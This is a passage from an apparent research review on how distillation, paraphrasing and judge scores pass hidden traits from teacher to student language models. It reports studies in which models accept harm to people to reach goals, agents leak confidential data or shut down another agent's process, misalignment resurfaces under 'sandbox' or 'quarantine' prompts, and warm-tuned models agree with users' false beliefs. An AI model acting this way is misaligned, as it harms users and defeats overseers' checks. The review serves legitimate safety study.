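The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more hesitant when only property was at risk. Qwen2.5 accepted property loss to reach its goal in 93.5 percent of these scenarios before training and 85.4 percent afterwards, so some of what it learned may have been general caution.

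The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points in harm avoidance, close to the 31.4 points between the Qwen teachers, but their students differed far less. The gap between students was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. The study did not establish why. Similar differences between teachers can produce a large difference between students or almost none, depending on the models.

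The trait also did not spread to every kind of safety behavior. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students' scores showed no consistent order. This is weak evidence against inheritance, because the teachers scored nearly the same on those tests and so had almost no difference to pass on. But in a test of agents under pressure, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose a forbidden tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher when the tool had an openly harmful name. The results were less uniform when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name.

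### Looking for the carrier

The researchers first tested whether the trait was carried by divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would choose different next words, which made up about 2 percent of the text. They trained new students that could read the words at those positions but did not learn to reproduce them. The gap fell by 29 percent for Qwen2.5, to 19.6 points, and by 59 percent for Granite, to 9.5 points. When they did the same with an equal number of random positions, the gap was 27.1 points for Qwen2.5 and 26.1 for Granite.

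The Granite result is more convincing than the Qwen2.5 result because 9.5 points is well below the gap in any of Granite's unmasked runs. One unmasked Qwen2.5 run had a gap of 18.7 points, so chance in training can produce a difference as large as the one attributed to masking. Masking left a substantial gap in both students, whereas it had removed nearly all of the transfer in earlier experiments with number lists, so written solutions probably carry the trait in other ways as well.

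A reader would probably not notice the divergence tokens. The forty most frequent ones for each teacher are mostly common words, punctuation and formatting, and none relates to harm or safety. The signal also depends on where a word occurs. "How" was a divergence token in 35 percent of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but in none of those in the other teacher's. Counting words could miss this difference because it doesn't distinguish one "how" from another.

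The two sets of answers still differed in spacing. In the study's token counts, a full stop followed by a blank line appeared about 31,900 times in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and about 7,500 times in the harm-avoiding teacher's, although the second set was slightly longer. A reader with both sets could have used this to tell them apart, but would have had no reason to connect blank lines with a tolerance for injuries. The researchers did not test a style classifier on the teachers or the students, so it is unknown whether the students copied this habit, or whether those that copied more of it also took on more of the trait.

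Next, the researchers had each of the three student models, before any training, rewrite all the teachers' answers in its own words. Students trained on the rewritten answers still differed in the expected direction in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The rewriter also influenced the students. Qwen2.5 students of the untouched teacher became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding when Ministral had rewritten the answers and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding when Granite had.

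Qwen2.5's rewriting may not have changed the text very much, however. More than 90 percent of the words from the original divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the rewritten answers, and 63 to 66 percent were divergence tokens again. Of the words from randomly chosen positions where the teachers had agreed, only 6 to 12 percent were divergence tokens after the rewrite. A rewriter that kept the facts but reorganised the whole solution might have removed more of the trait.

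The last test used on-policy distillation. Qwen2.5 and Granite wrote their own answers to the same questions, and a Qwen3-32B teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 28.4 percent of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8 percent with the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, the figures were 33.4 and 42.5 percent. The teachers' probabilities alone were therefore enough to pass on the trait, though the gaps were much smaller than those from written answers, and for Qwen2.5 nearly all of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher.

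Later training made the trait less obvious but did not remove it. After general preference training on safety data, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 65.5 percent of scenarios, up from 28.0 percent. A Granite student of the untouched teacher reached 72.5 percent after the same training. Seeing such a large improvement, the first student's developer could easily conclude that the teacher's attitude was gone.

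### Opinions passed on in option labels

A student can also acquire opinions from answers that contain no prose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer survey questions as one of two groups of Americans would. The groups differed by political party, education or religion, and the researchers used only questions on which their majorities disagreed. If a model sides with the first group's majority on *n*₁ questions and with the second's on *n*₂, its agreement score is

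*n*₁ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither group.

Liu and colleagues then used these models as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task sets, none about opinions, and three small student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families trained on the answers. When students had teachers that favoured opposite groups, their agreement scores differed in the same direction as their teachers'. This held for every task set, student model and way of dividing the population (three of each). The difference also appeared on survey questions that the teachers had not trained on.

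In one task set each answer was only a number identifying an option, and in another it was a letter. Such data have no vocabulary, tone or formatting, and no readable hint of a political party. The student can learn only from which options the teacher chose. It trained on the teacher's answers whether or not they were correct, so the teacher's mistakes may be part of the signal. That was not possible in *Imprinting*, where every answer was correct.

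A habit of choosing certain numbers could explain some of the effect in the first task set, but not all of the results. The teachers had learned to answer surveys with option numbers, so they might have passed on a preference for numbers that happened to match one group's opinions. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the opinions also passed through letters and through written solutions to maths problems.

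### The same meaning in other words

A developer might hope that wholesome content in the first model's stories would outweigh whatever their wording carries. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) held content fixed to isolate the effect of wording. They asked GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. In some runs, its system prompt told it that it loved a particular animal. An automated judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that mentioned the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

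Students of teachers prompted to love dolphins named dolphins as their favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher without that prompt. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted the animal they loved, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher still increased their preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, and the increase for eagles was 12.8 points. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, its students' preferences did not change significantly, so frequent mentions of dolphins cannot explain the result.

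Gisler and colleagues also looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher overused. "Wave" appeared five times in its 10,000 paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's 10,000, and the word fitted the sentences where it appeared. No readable association with dolphins seems to have remained in the paraphrases of unrelated sentences. A second automated judge helped find a few paraphrased insults that had become milder, at most 0.3 percent of those checked. But the researchers did not have people check the paraphrases, and they used no statistical test in their search for overused words.

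A story corpus could therefore convey one attitude through its plot and another through its wording. However, the teacher and student here were the same model, so the experiment does not show that paraphrases can carry a preference to an unrelated model. Within one model, such transfer seems quite general, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through all eight new kinds of task it tested.

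### Prose that works on other models

Written answers to open questions generally carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that students from several other families could pick up a teacher's fondness for a country, a religion or a politician from short, ordinary-looking answers. After training on answers from a Gemma teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan, a Qwen student named him in 96 percent of its answers to questions about favourites, a Llama student in 74 percent and a newer Gemma model in 6 percent. Students trained on the same kind of answers from a teacher without the preference never named him.

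A reader could see some of the associations in this text. One answer by a teacher model fond of the United Kingdom addressed a grieving friend as "love", and another listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. People who write about bin liners are often British, and any model trained on a lot of human text can learn such links. The link between owls and a number like 384, however, exists only inside a particular model. This difference probably explains much of why traits can pass between model families through prose but usually not through numbers. Blank and colleagues found something similar in their work on steering. Adding a trait's direction to a model's activations made the model better at predicting text written by a copy of itself with that trait, but helped less reliably with another model's text.

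The preference still passed after Draganov and colleagues removed the answers that an informed judge found suspicious, and after another model paraphrased every answer, so obvious associations were not the whole explanation. Comparing word frequencies with those in the same teacher's neutral answers did not reliably stop it either. They also trained a classifier to tell which of five sets an answer came from, one neutral and four with different preferences. It was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Sun and colleagues' classifier recognised the source of almost every answer, but it had longer texts and had to distinguish five different chatbots. It is evidently much easier to identify which model wrote an answer than which preference a model has.

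*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the story corpus in the running example. Teacher models with a bias against a social group, for instance poor people or Muslims, wrote fiction on unrelated prompts. Filters removed every story that referred to the group directly or indirectly. Student models trained on the remaining stories were then asked questions that gave too little information to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown". Their score for choosing the stereotyped answer rose by an average of 16 to 25 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. These averages somewhat overstate the effect because they use the point in training at which each bias was strongest.

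The stories had much less effect when the teacher and student came from different model families. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points after training on a Mistral teacher's stories and by 6.6 points after training on a Llama teacher's. OLMo's score rose by 13.5 points with stories from its own family and fell by 2.7 points with Llama's. Nobody could find the target group in the text, but the characters and plots could easily carry subtler associations that the filters cannot exclude.

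Cho and colleagues found no meaningful effect when the teachers wrote maths solutions, and concluded that maths leaves too little freedom of expression to carry traits. But Liu and colleagues found that opinions passed through maths solutions. The studies used different models, traits and comparisons. Cho and colleagues compared each student with its earlier self, while Liu and colleagues compared students of teachers with opposite opinions, which can reveal a small influence that the general effects of fine-tuning would hide. The first result is therefore not enough to show that maths data are safe.

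### A judge's scores

Model judges often score a student's answers during reinforcement learning, and the student never sees any text by the judge. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's preferences can still get through. Their students wrote lists of invented words or of decimal numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's own starting model with a fondness for some animal, and its score for a list was the log-probability that it would have written that list itself. The student produced eight lists at a time, and training turned each score *r* into an advantage,

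*A* = (*r* − mean of the eight scores) ÷ (their standard deviation).

Training made lists with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so the student learned only which of its own attempts the judge rated above the rest.

Kim and Choi compared students whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the student's preference moved reliably towards its own judge's animal. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score on which the two judges disagreed, the effect disappeared, although training changed the students as much as before. The features that carried the preference had no meaning a reader could recognise. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.

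The students did not necessarily inherit a liking for the animal. Judges that were told they hated the animal largely kept the same preferences among number lists, so the mere mention of the animal seems to explain much of the effect. The shifts were also tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 percent, and the animals that students named hardly changed.

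Kim and Choi also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. A judge that favoured harshness led a Qwen student to describe itself as harsher, although the student wrote only meaningless strings. The choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by at most one percentage point, and in two of the twelve set-ups the student moved away from the judge's preference. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. These results may also not apply to most judges used in practice, which are asked for a rating rather than the probability that they would write the text themselves. The experiment shows that scores can transmit a trait, but written answers seem a far bigger concern.

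### Harmful records with the harm removed

Synthetic documents can also include records of an agent's actions, with no prose beyond tool names and the agent's inputs. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 such records in which an agent sometimes does something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. A Llama model trained on them leaked confidential information in 24.9 percent of trials of a staged dilemma, up from 4.6 percent before training. After Gemini removed every harmful step from the records, a model trained on the remaining steps still leaked in 24.6 percent of trials.

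Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so Dixit also trained models on records that were harmless from the start. The leak rate was 15.5 percent with records by Gemini and 7.3 percent with a public collection of tool-use examples. About half of the increase from the filtered records can therefore be explained without hidden intent. The rest suggests that something remained after the harmful steps were removed. The tool names were ordinary, and Dixit leaves open whether the wording or the order and choice of steps carried it. The leak rates also come from a single prompt, and other tests for scheming found none.

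The harmful intent in these records came from the instructions, so this result is not evidence that Gemini passed on its own character. In a more relevant comparison, both models wrote records for the same tasks under harmless instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's records produced a leak rate of 11.0 percent, and Gemini's produced 15.5 percent. Which model wrote the records apparently mattered even when neither was given a harmful role. But Dixit did not test how often Gemini and Claude themselves leak, so the difference cannot be called inheritance.

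### Premise 3 and teachers nobody designed

Premise 3 requires the teacher's style and traits to pass together, in related amounts. But option labels and judges' scores can pass on a trait without containing any of the teacher's prose, just as number lists can, so style markers would miss these cases too.

The students in *Imprinting* learned from written answers and probably copied some of Qwen3-32B's style, although nobody measured this. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers were versions of the same model, so a phrase typical of Qwen3-32B would probably have become more common in the students of both. An observer could correctly identify the teacher's family from that phrase, but not which version taught the student, even though the two groups of students differed by 15 to 28 points in how often they put people at risk. To tell the groups apart by style, the observer would need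 a marker that differs between the two versions, and would also have to know which trait goes with it.

Most of these results come from teachers that researchers built or prompted to have a strong trait, and a commercial model's traits may be weaker. Other training data could also weaken the effect considerably. In one of Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the share of the training answers that came from the biased teacher, not on their number.

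Figures that *Imprinting* reports but does not compare give some evidence that students inherit ordinary differences between released, unaltered teacher models. Unaltered Qwen3-32B avoided harm 13.7 points more often than unaltered Mistral-Small. Its students also avoided harm more often than Mistral-Small's students, by 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 and 13.7 points for both Ministral and Granite. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two teachers differ in many other ways and their students may have trained on somewhat different questions.

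If students inherit caution from their teachers, style could help predict how cautious a student will be. Qwen and Mistral models also write differently, so recognising Qwen's style in a student would be a reason to expect it to be more cautious than one that writes like Mistral. However, that expectation would come from having tested the two teachers, and the style would only help identify which one the student learned from.

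## Style that spreads without the values

If a student model writes like its teacher, that is a reason to expect the teacher's caution or flattery only if students that pick up the style usually pick up the trait too. If too many pick up the style without the trait, style is useless as a warning. The best-known candidate for such a case is a poor example, and the clearest case took deliberate effort to produce.

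### The ChatGPT imitators

In early 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public sets of its answers, then fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

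The imitators had picked up the style. For a rough upper limit on similarity, the researchers also measured how closely a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt resembled the first.

| Resemblance to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does (%) | 13 | 50 | 81 | 83 |
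| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does (%) | 2 | 40 | 48 | 55 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 57 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

After training to imitate ChatGPT, the models did worse on a test of factual questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10 percent. ChatGPT scored 31 percent. When asked to compare two methods of reinforcement learning, the best imitator followed ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

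Factual accuracy is a capability, not a value, so this result doesn't show that the style spread without the values. How much a model knows doesn't determine whether it is honest. The facts were missing because the general conversations didn't contain them. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the larger model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling the test, its score rose to 27 percent.

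Facts may be unusually hard to pass on. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) trained four models on text they had written themselves and a teacher had scored. All four learned a new skill, getting more than 95 percent of their attempts exactly right, but none got much beyond 30 percent when the task depended on facts they had never seen. The teacher gave high probability to the correct digits, but the students couldn't tell the candidates apart. Caution is probably more like the skill, because most students can already write both careful and reckless answers, and training only has to change how often they write each. If so, we can learn very little from the imitators' poor knowledge about whether they took on ChatGPT's values.

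One result in the 2023 study suggests that the imitators picked up a trait as well as a style. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic language and decline questionable requests. The more ChatGPT text the imitators trained on, the less toxic their answers to a standard set of prompts became, because they learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues call this inheriting the teacher's "safety and toxicity style". That label fits the stock phrases of a refusal, but a lasting tendency to refuse is a trait.

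The toxicity result probably shows that a trait passed from ChatGPT to the student, but this isn't certain. An automatic scorer judged toxicity from the wording, so a student that had learned only ChatGPT's formal manner might also have scored well. The study also compared the student with the base models, and training on text from any polite assistant might have had the same effect. Even so, the study contains some evidence that a trait passed along with the style, although people could easily take the study as proof that only style passes on.

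### Risky advice in German and in verse

The cleanest separation of style from values comes from work on inoculation prompting. Training data often teaches a useful habit and a harmful one together, and this method is one way to keep only the useful one. The model trains on harmful examples with a system prompt that describes it as an assistant that gives dangerous advice. Because the prompt already accounts for the harm, fitting the examples requires less of a shift toward harmful behavior in general. When the prompt is later removed, the model behaves better than one trained without it.

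O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to get the same effect with an invented token whose meaning the model had to learn first. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave inside a quarantine context, marked by the invented token, and behave well everywhere else. They then taught the model to chat and fine-tuned it on 18,447 exchanges in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. During this fine-tuning, they kept the invented token in the system prompt.

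They prepared five versions of the exchanges and trained a separate model on each. One version kept the original wording, and the other four rewrote the assistant's answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or rhyming verse. The users' questions and the bad advice stayed the same. In each version, for instance, the assistant tells a parent saving for college to buy little-known cryptocurrencies.

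The researchers then tested the models without the token. On new questions of the same kind, the misalignment rate averaged 0.21, compared with 0.49 for models that had not read the special documents. On six broader tests, on topics such as deception and the model's stated goals, the averages were 0.17 and 0.41. Each average covers all five versions, including the one with no special style. But the styles carried over to both sets of questions. German and Shakespearean English spread about as well as they did under inoculation prompting, while capitals and verse spread somewhat less.

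An observer who treated German answers as a marker of harmful training would have flagged the inoculated model along with the ordinary one, although the inoculated models were on average less than half as misaligned. The observer would have learned little about how misaligned a model had become from the fact that it had picked up the style of the bad advice.

Putting the token back into the system prompt shows the same separation inside a single model. Misalignment rose sharply, to about the level of a model trained with the same prompts but without the special documents. Use of the trained style rose only a little, because it was already high. On a personality questionnaire, the inoculated models scored low for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism without the token and near the top of the scale with it. The model had learned to use the style everywhere but to adopt the harmful persona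 mainly when the token was present.

That result also weakens the case for calling these models false alarms, because the harmful behaviour was still there. O'Brien and colleagues tried prompts that resembled the training prompts but left out the token:

| System prompt | Misalignment on risky-advice questions | Misalignment on the broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
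| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Before fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 and 0.02, so the words "sandbox" and "simulation" did not cause the misbehaviour on their own. A developer might easily use either word when setting up a test. If a trait counts as acquired whenever a realistic prompt brings it out, these models had acquired much of it, and German would have been a false alarm only in ordinary use.

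The method is also unreliable. It didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but not noticeably on risky-advice questions. Adding more documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, misalignment on risky-advice questions fell to 0.26 with 300 million tokens of documents but rose to 0.38 with 1.8 billion. Documents about a context in which the AI relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though generally by less than documents about unsafe behaviour, so the meaning of the documents explains only part of the effect. Plain inoculation prompting did at least as well overall. The separation of style from misalignment therefore doesn't depend on the invented token, but it shouldn't be expected by default.

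Without inoculation, the style and the misalignment spread together, so an observer who saw one of those models suddenly answer in rhyme would have been right to test it. How well the style warned of misalignment depended on the training procedure, and the observer could not have told from the style alone which procedure the developer had used.

### Why an imposed style may come away easily

German and rhyming verse are unusual style markers. The base model was trained on a great deal of German written by people of every character, so that training would not have linked the language to bad advice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may only have had to select a style the model could already produce. A different model added styles by translating or rewriting the answers as instructed, and a simple program produced the capitals. The experiment therefore separated two properties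 of a dataset, neither of which had to be part of any teacher's own character.

A persona's own tone could be much harder to separate from its values. If a model habitually reassures people, its warm phrases and its reluctance to deliver bad news may come from the same tendency, in which case a student that learns one has learned part of the other. No one has tried, in a comparable experiment, to keep such a tone while removing the disposition behind it. "Quiet resolve" is probably somewhere between an arbitrary phrase and an expression of values. A cruel model could use it as easily as a kind one, but it is also the sort of phrase an author fond of steadfast characters would choose.

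Even an arbitrary feature can become tied to a trait if training presents the two together. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models both for giving dangerous advice and for obeying formatting instructions, such as ending every sentence with a particular word. The inoculated models kept their new skill at following instructions outside the quarantine context. But some of the misalignment returned when test questions included similar formatting instructions, which had become a partial trigger for it. Models trained with inoculation prompting barely showed this effect, possibly because their prompts had already accounted for the harmful behaviour.

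For the developer in the running example, this suggests that "quiet resolve" could become informative purely by accident. If most of the stories containing the phrase also contained flattery, the successor might flatter more in conversations where the phrase appears. But that link would depend on this particular set of stories, and the next set might pair the phrase with something else.

### A Spanish habit and the direction of training

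Whether a style spreads at all can depend on the training formula. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) gave a teacher model correct worked solutions to science questions and told it to reason only in Spanish. The student, a smaller model from the same Qwen2.5 family, saw neither the solutions nor the instruction. The researchers varied which model wrote the training text, how they compared the two models' word probabilities, and the size of the training steps. They then used GPT-5 to check the language of 1,000 answers from each student.

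In most set-ups, the student took up Spanish almost completely. It largely kept to English when it wrote the training text itself and the comparison used the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match, but it depends on which set comes first. With *q*(*a*) for the teacher's probability of word *a* and *π*(*a*) for the student's,

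forward KL = Σ *q*(*a*) log [*q*(*a*) ÷ *π*(*a*)]

reverse KL = Σ *π*(*a*) log [*π*(*a*) ÷ *q*(*a*)].

Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to words that are likely under the teacher. It differs from the standard distillation loss only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for using words that are unlikely under the teacher, but hardly at all for leaving out likely ones.

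Suppose that only two next words are possible, English "so" and Spanish "así". Training adjusts the raw score behind each word's probability. Piskorz and colleagues derive the size of that adjustment, and for "así" the push upwards is

forward: *q* − *π*

reverse: *π* × [reverse KL − log (*π* ÷ *q*)],

where *q* and *π* are now the two models' probabilities of "así". If the student has been writing in English, it might give "así" a probability of 0.01. The teacher has instructions to use Spanish but can see that the text is in English, so it might give 0.5. If the teacher wrote the text, in Spanish, it might give "así" 0.99 and the student 0.5.

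| Text so far | Teacher's probability of "así" | Student's probability of "así" | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, by the student | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Spanish, by the teacher | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.15 |

In the first row, reverse KL pushes the student towards Spanish about a tenth as hard as forward KL does, because the student gives the Spanish word very little probability. In the second row, the student gives half its probability to an English word that has almost none under the teacher, and reverse KL penalizes that heavily. This fits the experiment, in which reverse KL preserved English only if the student wrote the text. Piskorz and colleagues hypothesize much the same explanation. With only two words, reverse KL would eventually bring the student to the teacher's 0.5 as well, but it starts slowly when the word is rare, and the training lasted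 only 150 steps.

Each combination of settings had one training run, and the student had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, it matters to an observer for a different reason than the German advice does. When a student keeps its own style, an observer looking for the teacher's style would miss any trait the student took on from the teacher.

There is some evidence that traits do transfer. In *Imprinting*, students trained on their own text with a reverse-KL objective still took on part of their teacher's attitude to harm. That study estimated the divergence at each position from only the word the student had written, while the Spanish experiment used the whole vocabulary. Tang and colleagues came closer to the Spanish set-up by computing reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, and they found that animal preferences transferred. In their on-policy experiments,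 a few hundred distinct passages, reused many times, produced about 90 percent as much transfer as 20,000 did. But a liking for bears is very different from a moral outlook, and their main students were base models with 160 million parameters.

Even taken together, these results don't establish that this kind of training removes a teacher's style while letting its values through, because the Spanish experiment didn't test values and *Imprinting* didn't measure style. The teachers also got their habits in different ways. The Spanish teacher was following an instruction about language, while the others had been fine-tuned towards an attitude. The *Imprinting* students came from larger models, in one case from another company, and might or might not have kept their own language under the Spanish teacher.

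An apparent difference between how style and values spread could be a difference between rare and common choices. Suppose that a student model is choosing between "wait" and "proceed", and gives "wait" a probability of 0.4 where a cautious teacher gives it 0.6. Forward KL pushes the student towards "wait" with a strength of 0.20 and reverse KL with a strength of 0.19, so the direction of the divergence makes almost no difference. Reverse KL blocks words to which the student gives very low probability, whatever they express. It would let through a mild leaning towards caution, but it would equally let through a mild preference for "however" over "but". The successor might therefore fail to learn "quiet resolve", if the phrase was very rare for it, and still pick up a dozen of the first model's less noticeable habits.

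A fair test would use three kinds of teacher: one with only a distinctive style, one with only a distinctive attitude to harm, and one with both. It would measure style and attitude in every student. It should include a subtle style as well as a conspicuous one, such as writing in Spanish.

### A shared voice and different refusals

Released models offer a rougher comparison. Most assistants, including Alibaba's and Mistral's, share the "AI voice" that a detector picked up in the PASTA experiments, but they differ more widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Imprinting* reports that, unaltered, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B complied with 29 percent of the harmful requests in one test, SORRY-Bench, and Mistral-Small-3.2 with 54 percent. On a second test, HarmBench, the rates were 4.5 and 19 percent.

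Inferring common values from the common voice of these two companies' models would have been badly wrong. But this is a weak false alarm, because the detector and the refusal tests may not have covered the same versions, and a shared voice needn't mean that either model learned from the other. A finer comparison of style could also tell the two apart. OpenAI's goblins can't yet count as a false alarm, because the published figures cover only words.

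## When tone and stance travel together

Writing in German or in rhyme has little to do with how a model treats the people it talks to. Warmth and confidence are more closely related to conduct, since a reassuring speaker may avoid contradicting anyone, and a very confident one may claim more than the facts support. Experiments on these tones give the best evidence that style can serve as a proxy for values. Researchers chose the tone or the flawed data in each experiment, so no student model inherited its teacher's own character, but the results do show whether changing a model's tone changes anything else about it.

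### Warm answers and false beliefs

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) started from 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT that users had made public. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 answers to sound warmer, using expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal wording and validating language. The researchers told it to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy of each answer, and they compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

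Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes. They used four sets of questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. Fine-tuning for warmth raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

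The increase also depended on what else the user's message contained.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

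Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. In the most important one, they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the comparisons.

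The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. If a successor became noticeably warmer, its developer would have good reason to test whether it agrees with users' mistakes, but its tone would be a poor guide to whether it helps with dangerous requests.

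### How much of it was the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree that warmth was the main cause. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and also trained models on the original, unchanged answers. These models often declined as much as the warm ones, or more. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 percent with either set of answers. Its mathematics score fell from 39 to 25 percent with the original answers but rose to 41 percent with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long training chats and short test questions.

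The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their larger models, while two of the three models in the later study had 8 billion parameters. Small models may be easier to damage. A cold rewrite is also not neutral, because direct, concise answers suit test questions. The cold control shows that training on these conversations need not cause errors, but the later study found that it can, even without added warmth. Some of the extra factual errors in small models may therefore have little to do with tone.

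The challenge is weaker on sycophancy. Before any fine-tuning, the three models in the later study resisted the user's opinion in only 4 to 6 percent of test cases, so warmth could hardly have made them score worse.

Shi and colleagues' own figures also suggest that warmth has a drawback. In a second experiment, GPT-4o answered the same prompts twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm for prompts that invited sycophancy. The researchers then tested whether the fine-tuned models stayed honest under pressure.

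| Honest under pressure (%) | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

A consistently warm tone lowered honesty in all three models, and a varied tone did better in each. The firm answers probably differed from the warm ones in what they conceded as well as in tone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone.

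Sycophancy is hard to measure separately from warmth. *FIGS* (2026) gives examples of warm replies that an existing scorer flags as sycophantic although they don't endorse the user's mistake. One way to check a scorer is to give it two replies with the same friendly opening and reasoning but different conclusions, one that the facts support and one that sides with the user. This was less of a problem for Ibrahim and colleagues because their questions had correct answers.

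Training data can make a model warmer without making it more compliant. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite conversations from one public collection in different ways. In one version, GPT-4o only made the assistant's answers warmer. In another, it also made the users sceptical and blunt, and had the assistant stay warm while calming the exchange. Training on the first version made two of four models easier to trick into answering harmful requests. Training on the second made all four harder to trick, and all four still became warmer than before training.

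One of the two safety measures counted any answer without typical refusal wording as harmful, so it depended partly on style. Even so, warmth accompanied more compliance in one dataset and less in another. An observer who knew only that a model had become warmer could not have told which dataset it was trained on.

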